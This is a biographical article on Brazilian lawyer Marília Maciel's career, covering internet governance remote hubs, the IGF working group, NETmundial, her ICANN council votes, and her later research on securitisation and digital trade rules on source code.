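# Marília Maciel: a career from Brazilian internet governance to digital trade policy at DiploFoundation

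## Legal training and early work at FGV in Rio de Janeiro, to 2013

Marília Maciel is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher who works on the rules governing the internet and, more recently, digital trade. She is Director of Digital Trade and Economic Security at DiploFoundation (Diplo), a non-profit that trains diplomats and studies digital policy.

### Internet governance and three of its institutions

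Internet governance is the making of rules, standards and policies for the internet. Governments pass laws, engineers agree on technical standards, and companies decide what their services allow. States agreed on a definition at the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations summit that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Their definition, in the Tunis Agenda, gives the work to governments, the private sector and civil society, each in its own role. The reference to separate roles left room for argument, because a government can read it as reserving public policy for states.

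An internet governance process is "multistakeholder" when governments, business, civil society and technical experts all take part, rather than states alone. *Multi-stakeholder participation on internet governance*, a paper on the website of the Association for Progressive Communications, argues that this is fair because people affected by a decision should have a part in making it. It also gives a practical reason, which is that a varied group tends to make better decisions and its members then help carry them out. The first problem Maciel took up was that people who cannot afford to travel to the meetings are left out.

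The United Nations set up the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in 2006 (Geneva Internet Platform, *Internet Governance Forum*). It is a yearly meeting on internet policy that is open to all these groups and cannot make binding decisions. A small secretariat in Geneva runs it, and the Multistakeholder Advisory Group, appointed by the UN Secretary-General, plans the programme. CircleID (2012) reported that the advisory group had 56 members for the 2012 meeting in Baku, 33 of them new.

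ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, has stronger powers over a much narrower field. It coordinates the domain name system, which turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address that computers use. Its policies bind the companies that run and sell domain names, because those companies sign contracts with ICANN or with each other under its rules. It has no authority over what people publish on their websites or who gets an internet connection.

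Brazil has its own mixed body, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which celebrated its thirtieth anniversary in May 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Diplo joins Brazil's Internet Forum and celebrates CGI.br's 30 years*. Officials hold nine of its 21 seats, and business, civil society and academics hold the rest. CGI.br oversees the .br domain and recommends policy, but it cannot pass laws, and a separate agency regulates telecoms companies. Brazil had therefore run this kind of committee for a decade by the time governments adopted the Tunis Agenda.

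### Two degrees and a research centre

Maciel earned her law degree from the Federal University of Pernambuco in 2005. While there, she won a grant from the state's research foundation, FACEPE, to study taxation and electronic commerce, according to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's short biography, *Marília Maciel*. She returned to the subject more than a decade later. In 2008 she completed a master's degree at the Federal University of Santa Maria in Latin American integration, the study of how the region's countries link their economies and institutions. She later did doctoral research.

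In these years Maciel worked for the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), a private teaching and research institution. Its law school in Rio de Janeiro houses the Center for Technology and Society, which studies the legal, social and cultural effects of information technology. CTS-FGV's *Center for Technology and Society* lists the centre's current projects, which tend to be about data protection, online platforms and artificial intelligence. Maciel's early work there was about copyright and culture.

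Maciel taught intellectual property law and led Cultura Livre (Free Culture), a project on how new media were changing intellectual property and the ways people produce and distribute culture. The Internet Governance Forum's undated biography, *Maciel, Marília*, lists both roles, along with some tutoring for Diplo from 2008. When she later stood for the GNSO Council, which manages ICANN's policymaking for generic domains such as .com, she mentioned that her undergraduate course had covered domain name disputes. In such a dispute, a trademark owner typically tries to take a web address from whoever registered it, so the topic involves both intellectual property law and ICANN's rules.

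From 2008 to 2010, by ICANNWiki's dates, she also represented FGV at the copyright committee of the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents, trademarks and copyright. Member states negotiate in that committee, and outside organisations can attend and speak. Its agenda included a treaty that Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay proposed in 2009 to let libraries and charities make and share copies of books that blind people can read. States adopted a treaty for that purpose in Marrakesh in 2013.

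In early 2012, the United Nations listed Maciel as a "project leader and researcher" at the centre. By November 2013 she was its coordinator, according to a form that ICANNWiki cites. ICANNWiki also lists one of her publications, *Internet Governance and Institutional Innovation: Brazil as a vantage point*, which the journal *World Economy and Politics* published in Mandarin. She also sat on a CGI.br advisory chamber on internet security and rights. Her easiest arguments to follow from this period are about how to take part in a meeting from another continent.

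### Remote participation hubs

Maciel traced the hubs back to a disappointment at the 2007 IGF in Rio de Janeiro. She told the story three years later at a workshop in Vilnius, recorded in a rough transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Remote participation in the IGF and in regional internet governance meetings* (2010). Brazilians had worked hard to let people join the Rio meeting online, but the plan fell through at the last minute over what she called political sensitivities, and the online chat never appeared on the screen.

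Early in 2008, volunteers formed a Remote Participation Working Group to improve remote participation at the next meeting, in Hyderabad. Their work plan, the *IGF Remote Participation Outline*, lists Maciel, Raquel Gatto and Rafik Dammak as responsible for the hubs.

A hub is a local meeting held in parallel with the global Internet Governance Forum (IGF) meeting. A university, a charity or any group of interested people finds a room with a projector and broadband, picks a moderator, invites local people and then registers with the IGF Secretariat. According to Maciel's *IGF remote participation*, registering for the 2009 meeting took an e-mail listing the host institution, themes of interest, expected attendance and any activities planned beforehand. According to the IGF's *Remote Hubs*, volunteers offered online training in the software, which in 2008 was DimDim, a product partly developed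 in Hyderabad.

During a session, people in the hub watch the webcast together, and by 2010 they could also read live captions. Anyone with a question gives it to the hub's moderator, who types it into the platform. The question then goes to the panel's chair, who takes it when the panel opens for questions. Hubs could also join by live video, according to Maciel (2010), in *Call for IGF hub registration*. The hub can use the rest of the time for its own debate on the same theme. Diplo's textbook, *An Introduction to Internet Governance (4th edition)*, gives the example of the Madrid hub, where people followed a session on cybersecurity in 2008 and then discussed the situation in Spain.

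Ginger Paque, a Venezuela-based colleague and leading member of the volunteer group, circulated the proposal *Remote Participation Project for IGF 2008* (Paque, 2008) with Maciel as the contact. It gave the volunteers' reasons for gathering in a room when anyone with a connection could watch at home. A person watching alone could drop out at any moment and never think about the subject again, while people watching together may develop some sense of commitment and a local network that outlasts the event. The local press would also be more likely to cover a meeting in its own city.

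The volunteers had to press the IGF for support. The Secretariat kept control of the webcast and the chat, and asked them to work only through hubs. A member of the Hyderabad host committee had told them that it actively supported the hubs, according to their *Summary of chat with Rajesh (Hyderabad) and other notes*, but they did not feel very supported. In September 2008, less than three months before the meeting, Maciel (2008), in *Urgent*, sent her colleagues a mild draft statement to the Secretariat that described the hubs and listed the organisations ready to host them. Paque thought it too weak and added a complaint that the Secretariat had neither acknowledged nor supported the effort. Maciel agreed, and added a request that the advisory group discuss the project that week and bring in the Indian hosts. Gatto, writing as a lawyer, asked for something more diplomatic, and they compromised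 on urging the Secretariat to help. When another colleague reported that advisory group members liked the idea, Maciel replied that the volunteers still needed formal support to get the information they needed and work properly with the hosts.

Maciel (2009), in *IGF remote participation*, listed nine hubs registered for the Hyderabad meeting: three in Spain and one each in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Serbia, Pakistan and India. The Diplo textbook gives eight in operation, two of them in Spain, and 522 remote attendees. The Secretariat then adopted the model. The number of hubs rose from 12 in 2009 to 32 in 2010, and the Internet Governance Forum (2011) counted 47 locations for its Nairobi meeting, with more than 823 people in them.

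The 2010 meeting in Vilnius offers the best evidence on whether hubs did what their inventors wanted, though the attendance figures conflict. The Internet Governance Forum's *Vilnius Meeting Participation Figures* (2010) reports that 77% of the people who travelled there came from Europe, while 81% of those in the hubs were in developing countries. It puts hub attendance above 1,300 and the developing countries' share of all participants, on site and remote, at 48.2%. But the Forum's chair's summary of the same meeting gives "more than 600 people" for the same 32 hubs. The larger number is probably based on the attendance organisers expected when they registered, since a footnote to the regional breakdown cites "remote hub proposals". On the third day Bernard Sadaka, who looked after the platform, reported that 24 hubs had connected. With 600 hub participants instead of 1,300 and the same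 regional mix, the developing countries' share drops to roughly 37%, which is still about twice their share among the people who were physically in Vilnius.

Maciel has written that she helped train moderators and assisted with hubs in more than forty countries, which is plausible given the yearly totals.

Some hubs had the after-effects that the 2008 proposal promised. Participants in Bangladesh, where about 55 people had followed one main session, wrote to Vilnius that they had agreed to set up a national forum. Others never started. An Egyptian official at the workshop said her government had turned down requests to run a hub because it lacked the money and time to mobilise people. At the workshop itself, a panellist at the Philippine hub could not connect, apparently because of a power failure, and at least three of the six people logged in to the platform were sitting in the room.

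Lee Hibbard of the Council of Europe, who supported remote participation, pointed out that a panel can take only three or four questions, so most of a large remote audience will go unheard. Anriette Esterhuysen, who directed the Association for Progressive Communications, objected more fundamentally that remote participants listened and sometimes asked questions but rarely shaped the agenda. Maciel agreed, and added that part of the IGF's preparation should move online because the preparatory meetings were in Geneva, where people who lived nearby could always attend and people from developing countries mostly could not. She also worried that remote participation depended on personal trust between a few volunteers and the Secretariat, and that nothing in the IGF's rules would ensure it continued if those volunteers left.

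### The United Nations working group, 2011–2012

On the day of that workshop, 16 September 2010, UN officials were in Vilnius consulting on a group that would recommend improvements to the IGF within its existing mandate. The UN's Economic and Social Council had asked for the group in July. The group was to collect proposals from states and all other stakeholders.

The UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development set up the group with 21 member states, including past hosts of the IGF, and Kenya joined later. Business, civil society, the technical and academic community, and intergovernmental organisations had five places each. The five from civil society were Maciel, Esterhuysen, Izumi Aizu, Wolfgang Kleinwächter and Parminder Jeet Singh. Maciel's biographies call her a member of the group, which fairly describes her work, but the UN formally listed governments as members and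 the other twenty as "invited participants".

The working group met twice in early 2011 but produced no recommendations. In the United Nations' *Working Group on Improvements to the Internet Governance Forum* (2011), the chair, Frédéric Riehl of Switzerland, blamed the short time and a "significant divergence of views among member States". The Council extended the mandate, and the group met three more times in Geneva under Peter Major of Hungary. At the first of these meetings, it decided to list points of broad agreement without going into detail, according to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Chairman's summary of the meeting* (2011). It postponed the question of funding because nobody yet knew whether UN money was feasible.

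The group delivered its recommendations in March 2012, in the United Nations' *Report of the Working Group on Improvements to the Internet Governance Forum* (2012). The report kept the IGF non-binding and recommended that each meeting start from a set of policy questions and end with written messages showing where opinions converge and diverge. Non-governmental groups would propose balanced lists of candidates for the advisory group through a documented process, and the Secretary-General would continue to make the final choice. The report also called for a stronger Secretariat that publishes yearly accounts, and for more funding, still from voluntary contributions.

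In late 2011 the points of agreement had included replacing a third of the advisory group every year and limiting each member to three years, but both rules were dropped from the final recommendations in the search for consensus. Maciel seems to have dealt with the advisory group from the outside. Her biographies mention no seat on it, and the Internet Governance Forum's member lists for 2022 and 2024 do not include her.

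In *How should the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) be improved?*, Christoph Steck of the telecoms company Telefónica, one of the business participants, welcomed the result as proof that multistakeholder processes work. He was judging his own group's work, and the group had reached agreement partly by keeping its requests modest. Still, a year earlier the same governments had been unable to agree on any recommendations.

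The group adopted much of what Maciel had asked for in Vilnius on remote participation. It called remote participation "an integral part of the IGF" and recommended that all the yearly preparatory consultations stay open to people online. It also said that chairs should give remote and on-site participants an equal chance to speak, and that the tools should work over slow connections. The report does not show who proposed which paragraph, so Maciel's share in the wording is unknown. The group did not find a secure source of money for these measures. Remote moderators and technical costs were to depend, like the rest of the forum, on voluntary contributions from donors and host countries.

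## NETmundial and the ICANN policy council, 2013 to 2017

### Why Brazil called the meeting

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency had intercepted the calls and messages of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and spied on the state oil company, Petrobras. That September Rousseff condemned mass surveillance at the UN General Assembly and asked for international rules to protect privacy, free speech and net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike. In October ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, visited her, and Brazil then announced a global meeting on internet governance. Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt tell this history in *Extracting lessons from NETmundial* (2016), a study for the Association for Progressive Communications that draws on research by Maciel and others.

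ICANN had its own reasons to help. Its contract with the US government had become awkward after the leaks. Two days before Brazil's announcement, it and the other main technical organisations had called for ICANN to become more global. According to Maciel (2014), in *NETmundial and the future of Internet Governance*, Brazil wanted to use a gap in leadership. The United States had lost its moral high ground, and developing countries had a chance to gain power and revive stalled issues.

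The meeting, NETmundial, took place in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014. CGI.br organised it with 1net, a new coalition of business, civil society, technical and academic groups. Participants were asked to agree on principles for internet governance and to draw up a roadmap for its institutions. Surveillance had prompted the meeting but was not a main item on the agenda.

### Writing the outcome document

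Maciel sat on the Executive Multistakeholder Committee, which planned the agenda, managed registration and wrote the first draft of the outcome document. The committee had about twenty members, four of them from civil society. CGI.br appointed two of those four, and 1net coordinated the selection of the other two. Maciel later wrote that civil society had selected her, so she probably held one of the 1net seats.

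From 14 February to 8 March 2014 anyone could send proposals through the meeting's website. The organisers received 188, including 31 from the United States and 16 from Brazil. The committee split into two groups, one for the principles and one for the roadmap. Under guidelines they never published, members kept a paragraph if many contributors had raised its subject, if the whole committee agreed on it, and if they expected the full meeting to accept it.

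The public then had a week to comment on the draft, and 280 people left 1,370 comments. (Maciel's article, written a month later, gives a count of just over 300.) The secretariat's summary came out on 22 April, the day before the meeting opened. The committee had no time for a second draft, so its members worked through the online comments together with the speeches from the floor.

By the organisers' count, 1,229 people from 97 countries took part, and 38.5% of them represented governments. Participants discussed the text for eight hours. Speakers queued at four microphones: one for civil society, one for business, one for technical experts and academics, and one for governments and international organisations. Every speaker had the same two-minute limit, whereas at UN meetings governments usually speak first and for longer. Each round also included a remote speaker. The meeting had 33 remote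 hubs in 23 countries, ten of them with video links and interpretation. The hubs followed much the same model that Maciel and her fellow volunteers had developed for the IGF.

After the sessions closed, two small drafting groups revised the text on a screen in front of observers, who were not supposed to speak. People following from home could not watch the drafting.

On the last day the text went to the High-Level Multistakeholder Committee, whose 27 members included ministers and representatives of the other groups. They made several late changes:

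- ICANN obtained weaker language on separating its policymaking from its technical work.
- The United States had some text on mass surveillance removed.
- Brazil added a reference to the "respective roles" of the different groups, the idea that had caused so much argument since the Tunis Agenda.
- France changed a passage on the legal responsibility of intermediaries, such as hosting companies, in a way that some people read as support for copyright enforcement.

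ICANN's change is the hardest to defend, because ICANN had helped pay for the meeting and its chief executive was one of the co-chairs.

The closing session adopted the document by acclamation. Russia, India, Cuba and ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group speaking for some civil society participants, then criticised it.

### Maciel's defence

Maciel thought the document was a real step forward. Participants had agreed that human rights apply equally online and offline, and that companies' data collection needed attention as well as governments'. They had endorsed a "distributed, decentralized and multistakeholder" system instead of one central body, and agreed to interpret each group's role flexibly, depending on the issue. She considered this flexibility closer to reality than the Tunis Agenda. But the document was not binding, and it left net neutrality, jurisdiction and the meaning of "equal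 footing" for later. In the overview of *Beyond NETmundial* (Drake and Price, 2014), William Drake called the roadmap "a rather slight text".

She accepted some of the criticism. She called it unfortunate that the text did not require surveillance to be proportionate, and she objected that the High-Level Committee had little contact with the drafting but could informally veto passages just before the end. She replied to critics that a compromise could not please everyone and that the method could be improved and reused, perhaps at the IGF.

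That reasonably answers complaints about wording, but some governments doubted this way of making policy itself. Maciel reported that Russia had rejected the document and India could not endorse it as a whole. In Global Partners Digital's *NETmundial* (2014), Anja Kovacs examined the tension in India's position between multistakeholder and intergovernmental governance, while Grace Githaiga discussed why Kenya's government had not taken part.

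### A public space for internet policy

Four months after the meeting, Maciel made a broader argument in "Creating a Global Internet Public Policy Space: Is There a Way Forward?", her chapter in Drake and Price's book. She began with the traditional view that public policy belongs to states. On this view, people inside a country's borders form a political community, so they can debate common goals as equals. She argued that globalisation had weakened this arrangement, because networks of companies, officials, engineers and campaigners were now shaping policy across borders.

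Her next premise was that people already make internet policy without any central body. Network companies negotiate connection agreements that affect the price of access. Engineers, mostly from private industry, choose technical standards that can protect or weaken privacy. Platforms write terms of service that limit what users may say, and governments ask companies to identify users or remove content. But only a few governments have jurisdiction over the largest companies, so the rest struggle to enforce their laws and court orders.

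Maciel concluded that internet governance had a democratic deficit. Many decisions escape democratic control, partly because they cross borders and partly because the people who make them describe public questions as technical, commercial or national security matters. She also suspected that the people who join cross-border networks are the ones who already benefit from globalisation. These problems helped explain why many developing countries wanted a UN body, where governments could at least claim to speak for their people and every country would have an equal place.

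Maciel did not want to leave decisions to governments alone, since other groups do much of the work. She looked for a solution in the 2005 Tunis Agenda, in which states had called for "enhanced cooperation" on internet policy. They had never agreed whether this meant better communication between existing organisations or a new body where governments would decide. She doubted that a new summit would produce a better text and thought it would be reckless to abandon an agreed one, so the remaining option was to update it to fit what had changed since then.

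She then compared four designs for making or coordinating policy:

- India had proposed a UN committee of 50 states that would develop policy and oversee the technical bodies, with everyone else in advisory groups.
- Brazil wanted a single platform with full participation by all groups, but had not said how it would work.
- Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who had served with Maciel on the UN working group on the IGF, suggested a council linked to the IGF that would pass issues to suitable organisations.
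- Kovacs proposed a clearing house that would send each issue to a network of experts from all groups. They could deal with it themselves or hand it on, for example to an organisation able to negotiate a treaty.

Maciel thought Kovacs's design came closest to reconciling governments with everyone else. Still, she worried that narrow interests could capture the networks, because self-selection had so far mostly brought in men from developed countries. There would also be more meetings, so a small delegation might have to choose between following privacy and following infrastructure. It was also unclear whether one group could block a decision. If it could, deadlock would help whoever gained from the existing arrangements.

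Maciel wanted a stronger IGF and suggested tools for monitoring issues and sharing information between organisations, but she did not offer a complete design. The tools would help a small ministry find the right meeting but would not give it the staff to attend. Her requirements also conflict to some extent. A single entry point makes policy easier for poorer countries to follow, but it can concentrate the power that a distributed system is meant to spread.

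She was more critical of the NETmundial Initiative, a follow-up by ICANN and the World Economic Forum. Its organisers were inviting participants case by case, and she thought they were undervaluing legitimacy and democratic procedure.

### Two studies of the process

NETmundial was a partial test of these worries. Maciel, Zingales and Fink (2015), in *The Global Multistakeholder Meeting on the Future of Internet Governance (NETmundial)*, judged it a useful example of structured, bottom-up drafting, despite messy debates and procedural flaws. They counted 930 participants from 110 countries, though other accounts give different attendance figures.

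Brown and colleagues, who used that case study along with records, interviews and a survey, were harsher. They found that the organisers had made many decisions as they went along, which left the host with a lot of control. They warned that unclear rules often help the most powerful participants.

Respondents to the survey liked the consultation more than the final drafting. Ninety per cent wanted future meetings to take written contributions beforehand, and 55% accepted "rough consensus" as a way to adopt the text. But only 27% thought the different groups were equally represented in the drafting committees. More than half wanted a second round of comments on the document, which would also have given government delegates time to consult their capitals.

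Diplo researchers compared the wording of the contributions with the final document. Governments' submissions were the closest to it and academics' the furthest. Brown and colleagues treated this as a measure of influence, which seems too strong. A Brazilian diplomat was advising the drafters on language that governments had already accepted elsewhere, so government submissions might have resembled the result anyway. However, survey respondents also thought governments had done best and civil society worst. One interviewee shared Maciel's worry about blocking and feared that consensus gives powerful companies a veto.

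Maciel had inside knowledge of the drafting, but as a researcher on both studies she was also helping to assess her own committee's work.

### Looking back in 2021

Seven years later, at CGI.br's online *Seminário Internacional de Governança da Internet* on 30 March 2021, Maciel said the document was perhaps the best example of a text from a truly multistakeholder discussion. She also praised the IGF for inspiring national forums in countries with little tradition of open debate, such as Lebanon.

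Maciel complained that the IGF had never given rich and poor countries a place to work towards decisions. Governments had therefore gone elsewhere, including to trade negotiations whose documents outsiders could not read. There was also talk of a technology alliance of ten or twelve like-minded countries, none of them developing countries. She said people had argued a decade earlier over whether to discuss an issue in a multistakeholder or an intergovernmental meeting, but the choice was now between meetings open to all countries and small, elite ones. Brazil had also lost the leadership it gained after the Snowden leaks.

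Maciel was not sure that artificial intelligence belonged in internet governance. An AI system does not necessarily need the internet to run, although its developers may use it to collect and transfer data. She worried that European organisations were moving resources from privacy and security to AI, and suggested concentrating on the points where the two fields meet.

Laura DeNardis, an American scholar on the same panel, doubted that forums had much effect. She said internet governance is what happens in practice while people hold these discussions. She still thought the meetings were worthwhile because they help balance the power of governments and companies. São Paulo hosted a follow-up, NETmundial+10, in 2024, when some countries were using a UN summit process to reopen the debate about how to manage the internet, according to DFRLab's *Internet governance interrupted* (2024).

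### How non-commercial users take part in ICANN

In 2014 Maciel also joined ICANN's GNSO Council, whose decisions can bind companies. She belonged to the Non-Commercial Users Constituency, which is part of the Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group. The stakeholder group has six seats on the council.

The council had twenty voting members in March 2016, divided into two houses. Seven sat in the house for companies that run or sell domain names under contract. The other house had thirteen members, of whom six were commercial, six were non-commercial and one was an appointee. Most motions need a majority in each house, so the larger house cannot pass them alone.

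The council makes rules through a policy development process. A report on the issue comes first, and the council can request one with more than a quarter of the votes in each house or more than half in one. To start the process itself on a subject within its remit, the council needs more than a third of the votes in each house or more than two-thirds in one. It approves a charter for a working group, which studies the problem, invites public comments and makes recommendations.

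The council then votes on the recommendations before they go to ICANN's board. A majority in both houses is normally enough. A recommendation that imposes new obligations on certain contracted companies needs two-thirds in both houses, or three-quarters in one and a majority in the other. These thresholds appear in the voting record attached to Bladel, Austin and Forrest's *Transmittal of results of GNSO Council consideration of CCWG-Accountability Supplemental Final Proposal* (2016).

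Maciel voted in February 2016 to start one such process, a review of trademark protection in generic domains, and in March to approve its charter, according to ICANN's *NCSG Councilor votes on GNSO motions*.

### Her platform and votes

In her candidate statement, Maciel admitted that she was fairly new to ICANN. She promised to focus on policies that affected human rights and non-commercial users, and gave the accreditation of privacy and proxy services as an example. These services keep customers' contact details out of the public record of domain name owners. An activist may need that protection, but the police or a trademark owner may want to know who runs a website.

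Maciel also addressed the names of international non-governmental organisations. ICANN was adding many new domain endings, and each one gave outsiders another chance to register an organisation's name. In June 2014 the council had set up a working group on how these organisations, and intergovernmental ones, could challenge such registrations. She said that ICANN discussed several policies without properly considering their effects on developing regions, and promised to raise those regions' concerns. She wanted ICANN to balance its growing political role with its core work.

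Maciel's (2014) statement of interest, dated 19 September 2014, already lists her as a councillor, and she was still voting in March 2016. In January 2016, she and the five other non-commercial councillors voted for the final report on privacy and proxy services. The record gives no reasons, so it is hard to tell how satisfied she was with the result.

Her best-documented votes concern the end of US government oversight of ICANN's central technical functions, including changes to the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .br. The United States announced in March 2014 that it would give up this role, but many people wanted ICANN to become more accountable first. A working group produced twelve recommendations, and the council voted on them in Marrakesh on 9 March 2016. The GNSO Council's *Proposed Process for dealing with CCWG-Accountability Supplemental Final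 Proposal* (2016) allowed councillors to ask for a separate vote on any recommendation.

Maciel voted for a group of seven recommendations that passed unanimously. She also supported a commitment that ICANN would respect human rights, on which one councillor abstained. These votes concerned accountability, not the handover. The council's intellectual property members said that their support for the package implied no opinion on the handover.

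Later that day she sent the council the non-commercial members' reservations, in Maciel (2016), *NCSG councillors' statements*. She and three colleagues backed new rules on advice from governments but worried that the board would find it harder to reject that advice. In 2014 she had taken developing countries' demand for an equal say seriously, but she evidently did not want governments as a group to gain too much power over ICANN. She and four colleagues also wanted anyone materially affected by an ICANN decision to have an equal part in independent reviews of it. They insisted that ICANN's legal office should never evaluate requests to reconsider ICANN's decisions.

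The US contract ended on 1 October 2016. The Customer Standing Committee, one of the bodies set up for the new arrangement, first met five days later, according to the GNSO Council (2026).

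## Joining Diplo and turning from cybersecurity to trade, 2016 to 2024

### From course tutor to senior researcher

Diplo is based in Malta and has offices in Geneva, Belgrade and, more recently, Washington. It teaches postgraduate courses and shorter workshops on subjects such as internet governance, human rights and health diplomacy. Its students include diplomats, civil servants and NGO staff, many of them from developing countries. By 2016 it had trained about 1,650 people, according to ICANNWiki's *Template:Article of the Week 2016/19* (2016).

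Maciel worked with Diplo for years before she joined its staff. She tutored in its internet governance programme and taught a course on e-diplomacy. According to ICANNWiki, she also managed a project called Wikipedia and Diplomacy from 2007.

Her biographies do not give the year she joined Diplo's staff, but she must have changed employers while serving on ICANN's GNSO Council. She was on the council by September 2014, when FGV still employed her. A biography from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, formed in 2017, lists her as a Diplo researcher and still a councillor.

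At Diplo she became a digital policy senior researcher, a title she still held in 2022. She represented Diplo at meetings, wrote policy briefs and legal opinions, and developed courses. She also looked after the pages on e-commerce, internet access and the digital divide for the Digital Watch observatory, a website that follows digital policy. According to her Digital Watch biography, she is based in Strasbourg.

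Maciel did some of this work for trade negotiators, as a lead researcher on e-commerce for the Trade and Investment Advocacy Fund, a British government scheme that gives developing countries analysis, advice and training for trade talks. At a seminar in January 2020, officials from these countries asked for help with the technical side of World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiations. Maciel and Leonila Guglya then wrote *Addressing the Digital Divide in the Joint Statement Initiative on E-Commerce* (2020), her most detailed work on trade from this period.

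### The cyberspace commission

Her earlier work at Diplo was more about security. Two think tanks, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and the EastWest Institute, started the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. Its funders included the Dutch and French governments, Microsoft and the Internet Society. It launched at the Munich Security Conference in February 2017 and published its final report at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2019. It had 28 members, according to CircleID's *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019). Two of them, Anriette Esterhuysen and Wolfgang Kleinwächter, had served with Maciel on the UN working group on the IGF.

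Maciel was deputy chair for internet governance of the Research Advisory Group, not a commissioner, according to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *The Commission*. She and three other deputies moderated the group's mailing list and coordinated members' research proposals. Her exact dates in the role are unclear, but the commission's secretariat closed after publishing its last series of papers in December 2021.

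The commission released its main proposal in Delhi in November 2017, and its members presented it at the IGF a month later, as Digital Watch's *IGF 2017* (2017) reports. They asked states and everyone else not to seriously and deliberately damage the "public core" of the internet, or knowingly allow others to do so. The core includes the systems that route traffic, the domain name system, the cryptography that shows a website is genuine, and the physical cables.

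A state would clearly break this norm by corrupting the list of top-level domains, but probably not by secretly copying traffic from a cable, because the cable would keep working. The norm would therefore have done little about the surveillance that led Brazil to call NETmundial, and it does not bind any government.

### Securitisation, from cyberspace to trade

In 2014 Maciel was a doctoral candidate in international relations at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio), with a thesis on cyber security and defence. She later moved to information and communication sciences at the University of Bordeaux Montaigne, where her subject became the securitisation of cyberspace.

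Securitisation is the process by which people in authority redefine an ordinary political issue as a threat to survival. Barry Buzan and colleagues developed the idea in a 1998 book on security. Once the public accepts the threat, a government can justify measures people would otherwise reject, and it may bend or ignore the usual rules.

Maciel-Hibbard (2018), in *Protection des données personnelles et cyber(in)sécurité*, used this idea to explain why privacy was losing ground. In the 1990s many people had seen the internet as a place of freedom. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then cyberattacks on Estonia, Georgia and Iran's nuclear programme, they came to see it as a source of danger. Officials and commentators began talking about "cyberweapons", and defence strategies treated cyberspace as another battlefield.

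France is her clearest example. Two weeks after the Paris attacks of November 2015, it passed a law that let its foreign intelligence service intercept international communications without having to show that this was necessary or proportionate. In 2017 it ended a state of emergency that had lasted almost two years, but only after putting some of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

Maciel objected to the common idea of a "balance" between security and privacy because it implies that gaining more of one means losing some of the other. Many security measures do not intrude on privacy, and she wanted governments to try those first. She also thought that anger at companies such as Facebook had distracted people from what states were doing. The EU's new data protection regulation, the GDPR, did not apply to police investigations, which fell under a separate and more flexible directive. That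 directive did not cover national security or EU agencies such as Europol.

She put her hopes in the courts. The EU's Court of Justice had struck down a law on storing communications data in 2014 and an agreement on sending data to the United States in 2015. But she also wrote that courts almost always keep a security measure and only add limits or supervision, so the two rulings may have been exceptions. Securitisation is also limited as an explanation, because it describes how people talk about a threat but cannot show how serious the threat is.

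By 2022 her thesis was about the securitisation of trade policy, according to a conference biography from that year. Many trade agreements let a government set aside its obligations for security reasons, which gives governments a reason to describe trade measures as security measures. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an agreement among Asian and Pacific countries, has a security exception in its data rules that lets each government decide what is necessary, and the others may not dispute its decision. Maciel's undated Digital Watch biography says she holds a PhD from Bordeaux Montaigne.

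### How trade agreements came to cover software

Digital trade rules are clauses in trade agreements on matters such as electronic commerce, data transfers and software. Many of these matters also come up at the IGF. Unlike IGF discussions, trade agreements are usually binding, and a government that breaks one may face a formal complaint from another government.

WTO members began a work programme on electronic commerce in 1998, but only to explore the subject. That year they also agreed to a temporary moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films or computer programs. They kept renewing the moratorium until it lapsed in 2026.

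The WTO normally needs all its members to agree on new rules. Some members wanted to move faster and started plurilateral talks, open only to those who chose to join. They held exploratory discussions from 2017, began negotiating in 2019 and had a consolidated text in 2020, according to Digital Watch's *Joint statement on electronic commerce*. The number of participants later reached 86. They set up ten small groups to settle particular topics, including source code.

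Some regional trade agreements already contained source code clauses. Eleven countries, including Japan, Canada, Mexico and Vietnam, signed one of them, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), in 2018. Another, the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), took effect in July 2020. Proposals in the WTO talks borrowed from such agreements.

Guglya and Maciel worried about who was writing these proposals. Developed countries had submitted all the drafts on source code, and no least-developed country had submitted anything on any topic. Some of the obstacles were practical, such as untranslated documents and meeting schedules that small delegations could not manage. Maciel had made a similar complaint about the IGF's preparatory meetings ten years earlier. This time the result could be a binding rule that reduced poorer countries' freedom to regulate.

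### What a source code clause forbids

Source code is the instructions a programmer writes in a language people can read. For many programs, a compiler turns it into object code, which a machine can run but a person cannot easily understand. Buyers often get only the object code, and working backwards from it is slow and expensive, so they depend on the seller for even small changes.

Copyright protects the text of the code but not the idea behind it. A patent can protect the idea, but the inventor has to disclose it. Software companies therefore rely mostly on trade secrets, which need no registration and last as long as the information stays secret. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, already requires most members to let companies sue anyone who obtains or uses such a secret dishonestly, though it does not stop a rival from working out the same method honestly.

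Article 14.17 of the CPTPP also bars governments from requiring a company from another member country to transfer its source code, or give access to it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using its software. The ban also covers products that contain the software. Customers can still negotiate for the code in commercial contracts, and the article does not protect a government's domestic companies.

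In October 2019 Maciel opened a session on these clauses at the WTO's Public Forum and asked how negotiators could reconcile trade secrets with legitimate public policy. Digital Watch's *Trade norms on access to the source code* (2019) reports that one of her panelists, Quan Zhao of the International Trade Centre, said companies gain nothing from giving access to their source code and fear that hackers could use it. Governments want to protect consumers and national security and to check AI systems.

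The 2020 paper went further into what governments might need the code for:

- A safety agency may want to check the software in a pacemaker or a self-driving car before approving it.
- A tax authority may suspect that a program helps its users evade tax.
- A competition authority may want to know whether an online marketplace favours its own products over those of independent sellers.
- A ministry may be stuck with expensive software that only the seller can update.
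- An equality body may need to audit an algorithm for discrimination.

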